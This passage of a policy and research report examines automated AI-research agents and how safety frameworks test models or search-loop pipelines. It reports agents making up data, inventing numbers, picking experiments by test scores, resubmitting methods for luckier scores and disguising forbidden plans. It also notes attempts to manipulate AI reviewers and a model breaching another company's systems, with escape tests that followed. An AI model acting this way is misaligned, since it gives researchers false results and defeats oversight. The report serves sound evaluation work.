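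An acceptance therefore raises the probability that a paper is good from 5% to only about 8%, and a rejection lowers it to about 2%. A human committee with the error rates in the table would do somewhat better, with 13% of its acceptances correct. The Automated Reviewer would have to accept no more than about 4% of the bad papers for half of its acceptances to be correct.

The starting figure of 5% is an example. If 20% of the papers deserved acceptance, about 29% of the accepted ones would be good. The calculation also assumes that the reviewer makes errors at the same rates on AI-written papers as on the human-written papers in the test. The reviewer might make fewer errors on AI-written papers, because some have obvious faults such as missing sections, or more, because a model can write a fluent account of an experiment that went wrong.

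Some evidence suggests that the error rates are unstable. Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025), in *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*, gave an earlier version of the reviewer ten human-written papers, five of which human reviewers had accepted. It rejected nine and accepted one that the humans had rejected. Ten papers is a small sample, but this version was plainly much stricter than the one in *Nature*. Anyone who changes the model or the prompt has to measure the error rates again.

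*Can AI Evaluate AI Scientists?* (2026) used several models as reviewers to compare four automated scientists. This can reduce the effect of one model's quirks, but it doesn't help with errors that the models share. For example, if none of them sees the code, they can all miss the same fault in it.

### The workshop experiment

Human reviewers have also judged papers written by The AI Scientist. Lu and colleagues submitted three of them to an ICLR 2025 workshop on the limitations of deep learning, with the organisers' consent. Reviewers knew that some of the 43 papers under review were AI-generated, but not which ones.

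One paper received scores of 6, 7 and 6, and its average of 6.33 was above the workshop's average acceptance threshold. The organisers said they would very probably have accepted it, but the developers withdrew it, as they had planned from the start. The other two papers fell short of the threshold, and the developers judged that none of the three was good enough for the main conference.

People had filtered the system's output at every stage. They selected ideas that suited the workshop, checked that the code implemented the idea and ran without errors, and checked the formatting, but did not edit the papers. Lu and colleagues point out that without this filtering, the system would have produced the same three papers along with others, at a higher total cost. This is a fair defence of the claim that the system can write such a paper, but it is little evidence of how often the system does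 so, and the main text does not state how many outputs people discarded. Checking whether code tests an idea is also a large part of a researcher's job.

The workshop accepted 70% of its submissions. If each of the three papers had a 70% chance, the probability of at least one acceptance would be 97%, and the probability of no more than one would be 22%. One acceptance is therefore somewhat fewer than the workshop's rate would predict, but three papers are too few to show that the system was below average. The accepted paper also reported a negative result, which suited a workshop devoted to ideas that had not worked.

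### Faults that reviewers miss

Beel and colleagues looked more closely at what the first version of The AI Scientist produced. They ran it on GPT-4o with a template they had written for training a simple recommendation algorithm on one set of film ratings. The system generated ten ideas and the researchers added two. It judged all 12 to be new, including micro-batching, a well-known training technique. Five experiments failed because of coding errors. The other seven led to papers, four of which contained incorrect or invented numbers.

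One paper was about e-fold cross-validation, a way of testing an algorithm with fewer repetitions to save energy. The experiment was supposed to try 2, 3, 4 and 5 repetitions, but the system's code always used 2. The system also failed to rerun the standard method for comparison. In the results, e-fold cross-validation appeared more accurate than the standard method, which Beel and colleagues say is impossible by design.

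The system's own reviewer rejected all seven papers. Those verdicts may well have been right, but the reviewer missed the serious faults and criticised other things, such as the researchers' decision to use only one dataset. A reviewer that rejects nearly everything will reject bad papers even if it can't recognise what is wrong with them. The test was small, used one template and a 2024 model, and was run mainly by an undergraduate, so the failure rate may not apply to newer systems.

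Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, designed tests that would reveal particular faults. They tested two open-source systems, the template-free AI Scientist and Agent Laboratory. The task was to classify sequences of coloured shapes according to a hidden rule, and the researchers invented this task so that no model could have learned the answers in training.

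In one test, researchers secretly reversed 20% or 30% of the labels in the test data, so even a program that had learned the rule perfectly would score only 80% or 70%. Four of The AI Scientist's 20 runs reported 97% or more. The researchers found that the system had sometimes replaced the supplied data with a smaller sample or with data it had made up, and its papers did not always say so. They found no sign that it had trained on the test data. Agent Laboratory also replaced the supplied data in two of its 20 runs and disclosed it in neither.

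Luo and colleagues also tested how the systems choose which experiment to pursue. Researchers normally compare versions of a method on validation data and keep the test data for the end. The team took sets of five experiments whose validation and test results gave the same ranking, then reversed only the test ranking. Before the reversal, The AI Scientist's selection step chose the experiment with the best validation results in 82% of 200 trials and never chose the one with the worst. Afterwards, it chose the experiment with the best validation results in only 31.5% of trials and the one with the worst, which now had the best test results, in 49%.

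A careful person might also distrust an experiment with excellent validation results and a terrible test result, so the artificial reversal may exaggerate how often this matters in practice. It still shows that test results influence which experiment the system chooses. A system that chooses this way will tend to report a score that is too high, and readers of the paper will see only the experiment it chose.

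### Do newer models and longer searches produce better papers?

Lu and colleagues report that The AI Scientist's papers improve with newer models and with more search. Average scores rose with the release date of the underlying model, and a straight line explained about half of the variation, but each average came from only three or six papers. Scores also rose with the number of experiments in the search tree, based on 30 papers for each of four search sizes. The averages for the four search sizes were between roughly 3 and 4 on a ten-point scale, on which the workshop's reviewers used 6 for a weak acceptance.

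The Automated Reviewer produced all of these scores. Overrating every paper by the same amount would not create a trend, but newer models probably write clearer prose and draw neater plots as well as running better experiments, and a reviewer that is given only the PDF may give higher scores for all of these. The two trends therefore do not confirm each other as two independent measurements would.

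A larger search tree may also raise scores because it gives the system more results to choose from. Luo and colleagues showed that the system favours results that did well on the test data, so its papers could look more successful even if the research were no better.

Sakana AI called the first trend "a clear scaling law". In machine learning, that term usually means a formula that predicts performance from model size or the amount of data or computing. This trend uses the model's release date instead, and several things change from one model to the next.

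It is still plausible that the papers improved, because better models write code that fails less often, and the system's early failures were often coding errors. Blind reviews of papers from old and new models, by experts with access to the code, would show how much of the trend is real. Experts could also compare papers from small and large searches this way, knowing how many experiments each system had tried.

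### When the judges already know the subject

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes a "shadow evaluation", in which an agent receives the central question of an unpublished paper and the paper's authors review the agent's answer as they would a conference submission. The agent can't find the paper's results online, and the reviewers are unlikely to miss a basic mistake because they have spent months on the same question.

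They used two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026, one about the personas that language models adopt and the other about detecting when a model for tabular data is given unfamiliar data. For each question, Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use and separate GPU credits. It worked in OpenClaw, an open-source agent harness, with access to the web and several AI reviewing tools.

The authors scored the results 2 out of 6 (a rejection) and 1 out of 6 (a strong rejection). The agents had searched the literature, fixed problems with their computers and run hundreds of experiments without help. But they tested promising ideas on small or artificial datasets, dropped them too early and wrote up the failures as findings. In the personas project, the agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both agents left more than half of their model budget unspent.

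AI reviewers identified many of the faults that the experts later raised. The agents' own reviewing step never recommended acceptance, but they responded mostly by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. They also gave too much weight to the most lenient outside tool, which had recommended accepting early drafts. Kirgis and colleagues note that these reviews do not prove that the AI reviewers can judge research, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected every paper would also have been right.

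The experts knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. They were also co-authors of the evaluation, whose core team is known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. Mild bias is unlikely to explain such clear verdicts, but two papers are too few to show how agents would do on AI research in general. A software fault also forced the agents to restart 14 times in one project and five in the other. When the team repeated the project on tabular data with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own harness, many of the same failures appeared, although this agent used up its budget in about two days instead of leaving it unspent.

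### Research that a program can score

Claude Opus 4.8 did much better when Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave it a task with a measurable result. In this project from Anthropic, teams of five agents looked for ways to train small language models out of ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and flattery. Each type of behaviour had three to five benchmarks, scored so that 1 was perfect. For each benchmark $b$, the evaluator calculated how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score the new method closed,

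$$\operatorname{closed}(b)=\frac{\text{score}_b-\text{baseline}_b}{1-\text{baseline}_b}.$$

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these fractions, which is lower when results are uneven. A method that closes 80%, 80% and 10% of three gaps scores 40%, compared with 57% under an ordinary average. The evaluator also disqualified any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

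The best methods reduced all ten behaviours. On a benchmark the agents never saw, the top method beat the untrained model in every case. The researchers then used Petri, a tool that tests models in simulated conversations, and found improvements for almost every behaviour. This result is especially useful because nobody had used Petri to choose the methods.

For comparison, 28 researchers with experience in AI safety spent up to eight hours each and proposed 30 methods for seven of the behaviours. The agents' best method beat the best human proposal on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. But the humans submitted their ideas without seeing any results, while the agents could try again after each score. On three of the seven behaviours, no human idea both improved the score and passed the check on general abilities.

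The agents' figure is also the best of about 150 scored methods, so luck probably raised it, as it did for the winning agent scaffolds. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both problems and do not treat the result as a direct comparison. A fairer comparison would give people the same number of attempts, then retest the best methods from both sides.

The shadow evaluation used the same model as Anthropic's project, so the model can't explain why one succeeded and the other failed. The set-ups differed in many ways, but a likely reason is that the agents in Anthropic's project could find out within an hour or so whether an idea had worked, while those in the shadow evaluation had to decide for themselves whether a weak result meant a bad idea or a bad experiment. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that research on tasks that are hard to supervise can look convincing but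 contain errors that neither people nor AI systems notice, even if no system is trying to deceive anyone.

A score does not remove this problem entirely. A model that does well on tests for deception may still deceive people in situations that the tests leave out. The agents also found ways to raise their scores without improving their methods. After the runs, a monitor flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods as cheating. In 26 cases, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a luckier score. In other cases, agents had built training data that imitated a benchmark or tried to disguise a forbidden plan. None of the flagged methods was among those the researchers reported.

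### What a finished paper leaves out

Some faults are visible in the paper itself, such as a missing section or a conclusion that contradicts the results. *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (2025) reports that an automated check of submissions to Agents4Science, a 2025 conference for AI-authored papers, found only about 44% to be free of problematic references. The organisers also found attempts to manipulate the AI reviewers in two papers. But many of the behaviours described above leave no trace in the text.

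| Behaviour | What a reader of the paper sees | Where to find it |
|---|---|---|
| Testing on a small sample or made-up data | A high score on the named dataset | The code that loads the data |
| Choosing an experiment by its test result | One successful result | The scores of all the experiments |
| Never varying a setting that the study was meant to vary | A comparison that looks complete | The experiment code |
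| Reporting wrong or invented numbers | A plausible set of results | The saved output of each run |
| Giving up on an idea after a weak test | A confident negative finding | The research log |
| Resubmitting a method to get a luckier score | One score | The list of submissions |
| Raising a time limit or relaunching a script | Usually nothing | Each version of the code, and a record of processes |

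Luo and colleagues measured how much logs and code help in finding faults in a paper. For each of four kinds of fault, they gave Gemini 2.5 Flash 200 examples, half of them faulty, and asked it to look for the fault. With only the paper, it was right 51% of the time, about as good as guessing. With the logs and code as well, it was right 74% of the time.

Accuracy improved most for data leakage, where test data gets into training, rising from 45.5% to 80%. But the researchers created the leakage examples by changing the code and logs. If they left the papers unchanged, as their description suggests, nobody could have found the leakage from the paper alone. That part of the test shows that the model can find a fault in code, but not how often a careful reader would miss real leakage.

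Even with all the records, the model wrongly flagged 30% of sound examples. If one paper in ten had a given fault, only about 22% of the papers it flagged would have that fault, so a person would still have to check them. Without the logs and code, that share would fall to 11%, barely above the 10% expected from picking papers at random.

Logs can also reveal good behaviour that the paper does not show. In the shadow evaluations, Kirgis and colleagues found five cases in which a subordinate agent had invented or misreported a result. The main agent caught all five before they reached the final draft. The researchers found no significant reward hacking, and the agents tended to abandon attractive claims that their experiments did not support.

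Anthropic's project went further by making each agent write a short paper about its method, without results, before training began. One monitor checked the code for forbidden data, and another compared the code with the paper. The harness then locked the code and the paper, so an agent could not change its account to fit the outcome. This would be harder in open-ended research, where a good scientist often changes the plan after an experiment fails. A log could still record each change with the results known at the time, so that reviewers could tell a new hypothesis from one stated before the experiment.

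## Do safety evaluations and rules cover the loop or only the model?

Safety evaluations and rules mostly cover the model. Large AI companies test their models for dangerous abilities before release, and some use agent scaffolds in those tests to find out what other people could build. But when an outside developer puts a search loop around a model, generally nobody is required to test the new pipeline for such abilities.

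The companies' rules depend on capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that require stronger safeguards. A model can test below a threshold while a pipeline built on that model performs above the threshold in one narrow field. Suppose a model completes a dangerous task once in 10,000 attempts. A tester who makes 100 attempts has a 1% chance of seeing a success. Someone who makes 30,000 attempts and has a program that recognises successes has a 95% chance of finding one.

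Making more attempts is an expensive way to close this gap. If another party can make $N$ attempts, its chance of success stays below 5% only if the success rate per attempt is below about $0.0513/N$. A tester who sees no success in $n$ attempts can conclude, with 95% confidence, only that the rate is below about $3/n$. The tester therefore needs

$$n\ \ge\ \frac{3}{0.0513}\,N\ \approx\ 58N$$

failed attempts, or 58 for every attempt the other party can afford.

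Testing partial progress takes far fewer attempts. In the earlier example of five steps, each with a 5% chance of success, 1,000 one-shot attempts would have a 0.03% chance of producing a complete solution, while a loop needs only 100 attempts on average. A tester who tried each step separately 400 times would measure the 5% rate to within about two percentage points and could predict that a loop would succeed. But this works only if the tester knows the steps in advance.

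### What the frameworks require

Three of the four main texts are voluntary company policies: Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*. The fourth is the safety and security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. The wording of company policies matters beyond the companies because, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, these policies have served as a foundation for frontier AI laws in California, New York and the EU.

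The table compares their rules on elicitation, which is the effort testers make to get a model's best performance. Inference compute is the computing a model uses while working on a task.

| Text | Scaffolds and tools in tests | Inference compute in tests | What leads to a new assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4, July 2026 | Not specified | Not specified | A report every three to six months, or a model that is significantly more capable or risky |
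| OpenAI, version 2, April 2025 | The best scaffolds available | The most capable system settings, with no stated budget | A new frontier model, a much more capable agentic system, or a significant change in deployment |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Scaffolding and other aids, to reflect systems people are likely to build | No stated budget | Regular testing, and models with an exceptional rise in capability |
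| EU Code, July 2025 | What realistic misusers could employ, and the scaffolds and tools expected in normal use | Adjusted as part of elicitation, with no stated budget | A material change in capability, including from new tools or more inference compute, or in how AI systems use the model |

Of the three companies, OpenAI makes the most direct commitments on scaffolds. Its tests are meant to approximate everything an adversary could get out of a model, so testers use a version that almost never refuses. They should also fine-tune the model if OpenAI plans to release its weights. Because scaffolds keep improving, OpenAI treats the result of any single round of elicitation as a lower bound.

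Some of its thresholds also describe a system. The highest cybersecurity level refers to a "tool-augmented model", and one way a model can reach the highest biological level is by being able to complete a full engineering cycle once connected to laboratory equipment. It's less clear whether "the best presently-available scaffolds" would include a loop that makes thousands of attempts, because the framework sets no budget.

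In May 2026 OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets the EU and Californian rules and again treats elicitation as a lower bound. OpenAI (2026) said at the time that the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach. By August the company was rewriting that framework, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, but it does not appear to have published a successor by December.

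Anthropic has moved away from specific testing rules. Its first policy, in 2023, called for spending 1% of compute on elicitation and keeping a sixfold buffer between current models and a threshold, but it dropped both numbers in 2024. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) instead required testers to consider what a realistic attacker could gain from scaffolding, fine-tuning and expert prompting. It also called for a full reassessment once six months of improvements in these methods had accumulated, even if the model had not changed.

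The current version has neither requirement. Its thresholds refer to "AI systems", but its Risk Reports assess models, and a new scaffold for an old model does not by itself lead to an early update. Anthropic says it can't yet specify in advance which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold, so it relies on detailed arguments about risk. Its testers can still use scaffolds, and the company promises to put significant effort into investigating the case for risk, but outsiders have to read each report to find out what the testers tried.

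A company's tests of a model can leave out even simple forms of search. In a 2024 review of its first year under the policy, Anthropic found that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques such as best-of-N, in which the model answers several times and the tester keeps the best answer (review hosted at Anthropic, 2026). The company thought it unlikely that it had seriously underestimated its models.

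Both companies' thresholds for automated AI research partly avoid the choice between model and system, because they are based on the effect on research. Anthropic would consider its threshold crossed if AI progress doubled in speed and automation was a plausible cause. If effective compute (a measure combining computing power with better algorithms) normally grew ninefold in a year, it would grow 81-fold at double the rate. Any search loop that contributed to the speedup would count, whoever designed it.

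However, this measure can miss a powerful loop. Anthropic clarified in July 2026 that the threshold would not be crossed if AI tools greatly sped up research but other factors slowed it enough to leave the overall rate unchanged. That is reasonable for detecting runaway acceleration, but it makes the threshold a poor measure of what a pipeline can do.

### Who is responsible for an outside developer's loop?

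The voluntary frameworks bind only the companies that adopt them. Someone who calls a company's model through an API (the interface programs use to send it requests) has no duty under that company's framework to test the finished pipeline.

The law does not generally cover the search loop. In the EU, the duties for general-purpose models fall on whoever provides the model. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a developer who modifies a model becomes a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. A search loop that leaves the model's weights unchanged uses no training compute. Its developer may have duties as the provider of an AI system, but these depend on the system's use, and the AI Act exempts systems built and used solely for scientific research. California's law applies to companies that train models with more than $10^{26}$ operations,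 so it does not cover someone who only builds a loop.

| Task | Model reached through an API | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Test the model before release | The model's developer | The model's developer |
| Watch for dangerous use | The model's developer | Nobody can watch every copy |
| Test the finished pipeline for dangerous capabilities | No general duty | No general duty |
| Cut off a dangerous pipeline | The model's developer can close the account | Nobody can recall the copies |

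When a search loop calls a model through an API, the model's developer can see part of the loop. The developer could infer from the earlier programs and scores in the prompts that a search is under way, but might not be able to tell what the scores measure. The evaluator usually runs on the customer's own computers, and the customer can spread the calls over several companies' models.

When a developer releases a model's weights, testing before release is the main protection. Anthropic's 2025 policy noted in a footnote that safeguards might be unable to pass the policy's tests at all once the weights were public, because fine-tuning can probably remove the safeguards easily. OpenAI counts the release of weights as a change that can require a new assessment, even for a model it has already tested.

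A commercial service can also split responsibility between the provider and the customer. When a Google Cloud customer uses AlphaEvolve, Google supplies the models and the harness, and the customer supplies the evaluator. Google can test AlphaEvolve on dangerous tasks it chooses, but it can't test every evaluator a customer might write.

The EU Code comes closest to connecting these parties. It requires a model's provider to account for how people are likely to build the model into systems, including ways the provider knows similar models are used. A provider that learns of a powerful new kind of loop would so have reason to update its assessment. But the provider may not learn of it, because the Code does not require every loop developer to report it.

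### The case for testing whole systems

Harm would come from what a pipeline does, and the same model can perform very differently in different pipelines. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 in one harness and 99.9% in another. If 80% had been a safety threshold, the model would have crossed it only in the second harness.

Some behaviour also appears only in certain pipelines. For example, a test of gpt-5.2-codex in OpenEvolve would have missed the impossible circle-packing scores that the model produced in Vesper.

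OpenAI already tests some groups of agents together. In July 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI has since had teams of its strongest models try to escape their training environment, reach the internet or contact agents they should be isolated from. *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, 2026) describes these tests and how OpenAI reviews, at each stage, whether the combined protections are sufficient for a model's capabilities and access. This system-level testing covers OpenAI's own systems but not its customers' loops.

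In *Distributional AGI Safety* (December 2025), Nenad Tomašev and colleagues make the broader argument that general intelligence could first appear in a group of agents that have complementary skills but are not individually general. They call this possibility "patchwork AGI". Tests of each agent would then find nothing unusual, because the general ability would come from the agents' coordination. They propose controlled markets in which agents trade services, with reputations, human oversight and records that outsiders can audit.

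Search loops make this idea more concrete, because an agent could send a scheduling problem to one pipeline and a geometry problem to another, and get strong results in fields where its own answers are weak. But people currently do much of the work of connecting problems to a pipeline, by choosing the search space and writing the evaluator. A patchwork of loops would become general only if agents could also do that work reliably. The paper gives a good reason to test whether they can, but its argument is about what could happen, and it does not measure how close existing groups of agents are.

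### The case for testing models with a margin

The alternative is to test each model, assume that other people will get more out of it than the testers did, and add safeguards before the test results reach the danger level. OpenAI did something similar in August 2026. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) explains that the company concluded it could not rule out that Astra had reached the highest cybersecurity level. Under its governance framework, OpenAI has treated models as over a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence that they had crossed it.

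One argument for this approach is that there are too many pipelines to test. Twenty harnesses, ten dangerous tasks and three budgets make 600 combinations. Running each combination twenty times, at an average of $1,000 per run, would cost $12 million for one model and still not cover harnesses invented later.

Testers may not need all those combinations. Gideoni and colleagues found that much simpler loops often did about as well as an elaborate evolutionary pipeline. If that holds for dangerous tasks, testing one simple loop with a generous budget would show much of what a more complicated one could do. Twenty runs on each of the ten tasks would then cost $200,000, slightly less than Epoch AI spent on its further attempts at 68 open conjectures. These runs would still miss gains from a better formulation of the problem, which mattered more than the choice of loop on the uncertainty inequality.

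The evidence is mixed on another possible argument for model testing, that a new model usually adds more than a better loop. On ARC-AGI-3, changing the model from GPT-5.6 Sol to Astra in the same harness added 54.9 points, while changing Astra's harness added 37.2. On circle packing, moving the weaker model from OpenEvolve to Vesper helped more than twice as much as replacing that model with the stronger one. Spending more money can matter less than changing the model or the loop. For Astra on the Erdős conjectures, raising the spending limit from $300 to $1,400 per attempt increased the expected number of solutions from 2.0 to 3.2 out of 68.

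These results cover only a few tasks, but they make it unsafe to assume that the model always matters more than the loop. Anthropic's 2025 policy did not rely on this assumption either. It called for a full assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of improvements in elicitation.

Choosing the size of the margin is also hard. Keeping the model's reasoning and using compaction raised Sol's score on the public ARC-AGI-3 games by 25 points. Adding the same margin to Astra's score on the private games would have predicted 87.7%, well below the 99.9% it reached with similar features. The two sets of games differ, so this is only a rough check, but the older model's gain would have been a poor guide to the newer one's. Anthropic gave a similar reason for dropping its sixfold buffer, saying that the science of evaluations was not mature enough to predict the right size.

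The last argument for model testing is that a search loop helps only where something can score its candidates. This fits the earlier comparison, in which Claude Opus 4.8 did well on research with a measurable score and badly on open-ended questions. A poor evaluator also limits the danger, because the search may find candidates that exploit the evaluator but don't work in practice.

The protection this gives varies by field. A program can often check whether an attack on a test computer has worked, so cyberattacks suit a search loop well. Many biological questions need physical experiments, which are slow and expensive, but that protection may not last, because a better simulation or an automated laboratory can supply the missing evaluator. *Squeeze Evolve* also got good packings by relying on its models' confidence during the search, so a loop can sometimes run without an external score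 until the end.

On this evidence, testing only single attempts is too weak, and testing every pipeline is neither possible nor necessary. A sensible minimum would be to run each new frontier model in a simple search loop on every dangerous task that a program can score, and to leave a safety margin in case others build better loops than the one tested. Tasks without a good evaluator can wait, as long as someone checks whether one has appeared.

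### When a pipeline needs a fresh evaluation

The clearest reason to test again is a new automatic evaluator in a dangerous field, such as a simulator, a robotic laboratory or a model that predicts experimental results. It can make a loop useful where only single attempts were practical before. It matters most if its scores agree with real tests on candidates unlike those used to build it. An existing evaluator that starts to reward partial progress can matter nearly as much.

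A large fall in the cost per attempt can have the same effect even if the model doesn't change, because the same budget pays for more attempts. Suppose a model succeeds once in 10,000 independent attempts on average and the budget is $1,000. The chance of at least one success is about 10% at $1 per attempt and 63% at 10 cents. A tester should therefore repeat the assessment once a budget that was too small at the last test becomes large enough.

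If a pipeline's score was still rising when the budget ran out, the test did not reach the pipeline's limit, and testers should do a larger run before anyone relies on the result. If a new harness produces large gains on several harmless tasks that resemble the dangerous one, testers should try it on the dangerous one too. They should also retest a pipeline when its model is replaced, even if the new model scored below the threshold by itself, because the pipeline may add more to the new model's score than it did to the old one's.

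A pipeline that is safe when only a few vetted researchers can use it may not be safe after a public release, especially if the release includes the evaluator. The evaluator can be the hardest part of a narrow pipeline to replace, so developers should assess the evaluator before publishing it, even when the model is already public.

OpenAI promises to monitor new elicitation techniques and reassess its evaluations "as needed", but it doesn't specify a cost or type of evaluator that would require a reassessment. The people who run a pipeline will often know about a new evaluator or a fall in costs before the model's developer does. A duty to report such changes in dangerous fields would inform the company that already has to test the model, without making every small developer run a full safety evaluation.
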